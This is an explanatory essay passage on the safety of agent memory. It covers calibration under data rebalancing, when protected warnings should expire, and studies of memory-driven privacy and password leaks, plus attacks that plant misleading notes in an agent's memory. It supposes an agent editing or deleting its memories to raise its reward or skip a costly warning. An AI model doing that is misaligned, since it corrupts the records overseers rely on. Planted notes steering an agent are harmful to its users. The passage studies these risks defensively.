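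Balancing a dataset that has few rare cases can make a model's probabilities much less accurate. One of Liu's datasets had 34 rare cases among 2,417. When Liu discarded common cases until the two kinds were equal, only about 50 examples remained for training, and the calibration error rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the small number of examples, because another sample of that size gave almost the same error. But that sample was also balanced, so it had the same false base rate. With that base rate, a model that simply gave every case a 50% chance would have an error of about 0.49. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the false base rate from the effect of having few examples.

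The ovarian study gives a clearer sign of overfitting. When its standard model was trained on all the benign tumours, its predictions were about as extreme as they should be. When it was trained on fewer of them, its predictions were too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.85 where 1 is ideal. Both training sets included all 518 malignant tumours, so the harm came from discarding benign cases.

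Engineers should therefore keep the safe examples and add variety to the dangerous ones. In Liu's tests, adding synthetic examples raised the average calibration error only from 0.052 to 0.061, while discarding common cases raised it to 0.186. But interpolating between two photographs of children wouldn't produce a believable child, so the robot would need simulated variations of its encounter, including red vans with nobody behind them.

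Language-model agents can also generalise badly from one episode. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, imagines a household robot that sees its owner borrow sugar from a neighbour. When the robot is later asked to bake cookies, it walks into the neighbour's flat to fetch sugar because it didn't understand that the owner had asked permission first. Storing the episode more securely would preserve this misunderstanding.

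### When a protected memory should expire

A protected memory can become outdated. The robot may get a new camera, so its old pictures no longer resemble what it sees, or the city may ban parking on the street where the child ran out. Better brakes would change which distances count as dangerous.

A memory's age is a poor reason to delete it, because ten years without an incident could mean either that the danger has gone or that the robot has successfully avoided it. A better test is to compare the memory's cost with the loss it might still prevent. In the earlier example, remembering the child averted an expected loss of $50 a trip. If the extra caution costs 10 cents a trip, the memory is worth keeping unless the chance that the danger still exists is below 0.2%. With the lowest estimate of the danger, $1.25 a trip, the threshold rises to 8%.

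Ma and colleagues want old episodes rechecked, but they also warn that systems may repeat old failures if they forget too much. Engineers could store the sensor, software version, place and traffic rules with every dangerous event, so that a change in any of them triggers a new simulator test instead of a deletion. For example, a new camera might make the old pictures useless for training, but it would still be true that children run out between parked cars.

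The agent probably shouldn't make the final decision about which memories to keep. DeChant proposes that users should be able to read, add and delete an agent's memories, but that the agent should not be able to edit them. If an agent's reward depends on what it reports from memory, changing the memory might be easier than improving its behavior. A warning that slows every trip gives the agent a similar incentive to change or delete it.

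DeChant supports the proposal with argument, not experiments. Giving users complete control over deletion is a problem when the danger is to somebody else. For example, the owner of a delivery robot could save time by deleting a warning that protects a child. For such memories, it would be safer to require approval from someone responsible for safety and to keep an archived copy in case the deletion was a mistake. However, users may have good privacy reasons to want personal information deleted completely.

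### When more memory leads to unsafe actions

A growing memory can make an agent less safe even if nobody has tampered with it. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, May 2026) tested AI office assistants with eight memory designs. The assistants handled about 4,000 invented messages each for a medical practice and a university registrar, as well as real mailboxes from the energy company Enron. In a typical failure, a diabetic patient asks about medication and the assistant reveals details from another patient's record. In another, the assistant uses an old postal code from memory even though the current conversation corrects it.

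Failure counts alone would be misleading because the messages also changed over time. Enron's became more sensitive as the company approached collapse. The researchers therefore tested each memory with the same 40 requests after every 200 interactions, without letting the assistant save anything new during the tests. They also gave the requests to an assistant with no memory. They attributed a failure to memory only if the answer was unsafe with memory but safe without it, and the unsafe content came from a stored note. Another language model judged whether the answers were safe.

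The failure rate rose as the memory grew in designs that search widely through old notes, reaching 30% to 50% on the two invented sets of messages. It stayed flat with short-term memory, which favours recent material, often between 10% and 20%. The rates were lower on Enron's mailboxes but followed the same pattern. Shuffling the messages did not remove the rise, so the amount of stored content seems to matter more than its order.

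These figures don't show how often assistants fail in everyday use. The requests came from a pool that had already made at least one design fail in a trial run. The judge was also too strict. When a person checked a sample of its decisions, only 81 of the 161 failures it had attributed to memory were real.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that the judge's strictness raised the rates equally at every memory size and so can't explain the upward trend. But in their own figures, the judge wrongly flagged 17% of safe answers given with memory and only 5% of those given without it, so its mistakes might also have increased as the memory grew.

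In a second experiment, the researchers gave tool-using agents 20 programming tasks on OpenClaw, the system that emptied Yue's inbox, and on a similar platform called SecLaw. They planted unique fake passwords and keys so that a program could detect leaks by searching for them, without a judge. Before each task, they filled the agent's memory with up to 20,000 tokens of harmless notes about unrelated work. Leaks became more frequent with more notes in all seven combinations of model and platform. GPT-5.4 leaked in two of the 20 tasks on OpenClaw and six of the 20 on SecLaw. No agent pointed out the problem. The researchers suggest that the routine notes diluted the safety instructions and made handling passwords seem normal.

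The accumulated notes in both experiments concerned ordinary work, so the results don't show that storing warnings is harmful. They are a reason to delete routine notes sooner. Short-term memory was the safest design for the office assistants, but it would tend to lose a drug allergy that a patient mentioned months earlier. A system could combine a short memory for routine work with a small permanent list of warnings, but the study did not test that combination.

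The researchers also built a monitor that checks the retrieved notes for problems before the assistant answers, such as a note about a different patient from the one asking. It caught 97.0% of the failures in the medical messages and 98.4% in the registrar's. Judging by its published scores, roughly half of its alarms were false in the first case and 60% in the second. One suggested response to an alarm is to answer without any memory, but the system would still need to keep the patient's allergy records available.

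### Is forgetting cheap?

Forgetting often costs little, and can even help, according to Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, a study from June 2026. Their system, CURATOR, manages the notes of a language model on a small device. The model is frozen, meaning that its weights don't change. CURATOR gives each note m a score,

ρ(m) = (V(m) − λH(m)) / b(m),

where V is the note's value, H its possible harm, b its size in bytes, and λ the weight given to harm. It keeps the notes with the highest scores that fit in memory, and tries to shorten a note before dropping it.

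The researchers tested it on sequences of tasks in which later tasks conflicted with earlier ones. They also planted notes designed to mislead the agent.

| Method | Memory used | Task accuracy | Success of planted notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything, favour recent notes in searches | 287 KB | 52.8% | 75% |
| Delete the least recently used notes | 107 KB | 55.4% | 75% |
| CURATOR | 107 KB | 60.5% | 0% |
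| Keep everything, search all notes | 287 KB | 62.1% | 100% |

CURATOR used 63% less memory than keeping everything and was more accurate than the version that favours recent notes. Keeping everything and searching all of it gave the highest accuracy, but the difference was small compared with the variation between runs. Some of the benefit credited to forgetting may therefore come from avoiding a poor search method. Searching everything also gave the agent no protection against the planted notes.

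Wu and colleagues give two reasons why forgetting does little damage. First, a frozen model keeps its skills in its weights even if it loses its notes. Second, some notes are harmful. In an earlier study they cite, raw records of past tasks had a net effect of −26.1 on hard cases, while short lessons drawn from the same records had an effect of +3.3.

The first reason doesn't apply to a warning that the agent learned after its weights were frozen, because that warning exists only in its notes. The measure of value doesn't count rare, large losses either. It is

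V = p × q × a,

where p is how well the note matches recent questions, q is how much it improves answers on average, and a is how much the system has compressed it. None of these includes the size of a loss. If the robot's recent questions concern ramps and parking, the note about the child gets a low p. If it improves one answer in 100,000, its q is tiny, even if that answer saves a life. CURATOR also estimates improvement from how consistently the model answers, so an accident wouldn't necessarily affect the score.

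The harm term makes deleting a detailed warning about a rare danger even more likely, because it penalises notes that are both specific and far from the agent's current tasks. The benchmarks included no rare, severe event that would have exposed this weakness. Engineers could fix it by applying the expected-loss rule or by exempting confirmed dangers from deletion.

An exemption would make checking where a warning came from more important. CURATOR also penalises notes of doubtful origin, and without that penalty the planted notes succeeded 75% of the time. When attackers disguised their notes as the agent's own, up to 30% of attacks succeeded with 15 planted notes. CURATOR gradually removed most of the planted notes that got in, but a false warning in a permanent store would stay until somebody noticed it.

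### Dangers that never reach memory

A system cannot remember a danger it has never met, or one it met but did not recognise. A fleet's operators can still estimate the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If 60 of a fleet's 1,000 logged incidents are the only ones of their kind, the chance is about 6%. The estimate covers only incidents that somebody would notice and log.

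A simulator can create a dangerous situation before it hurts anyone. Starship blamed the Tallinn crash on four conditions that coincided. If a simulator can turn 20 such conditions on or off, there are 4,845 ways to choose four of them, and a computer can test every one. When there are too many combinations to test, a program can search for the ones most likely to cause a failure.

This search can find combinations that nobody had considered, but only of the parts it was given. It can also produce hazards that would never occur. Ma and colleagues therefore want evidence that an imagined hazard is credible before it influences a decision. Otherwise the robot would fill its protected store with fictional dangers and slow down for all of them.

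Search also depends on what counts as a failure. If the test records only collisions, a simulated robot that stops a few centimetres from a child passes. Engineers could later add a minimum distance to the test and, if the company still has the old recordings, check them for near misses that nobody had noticed.
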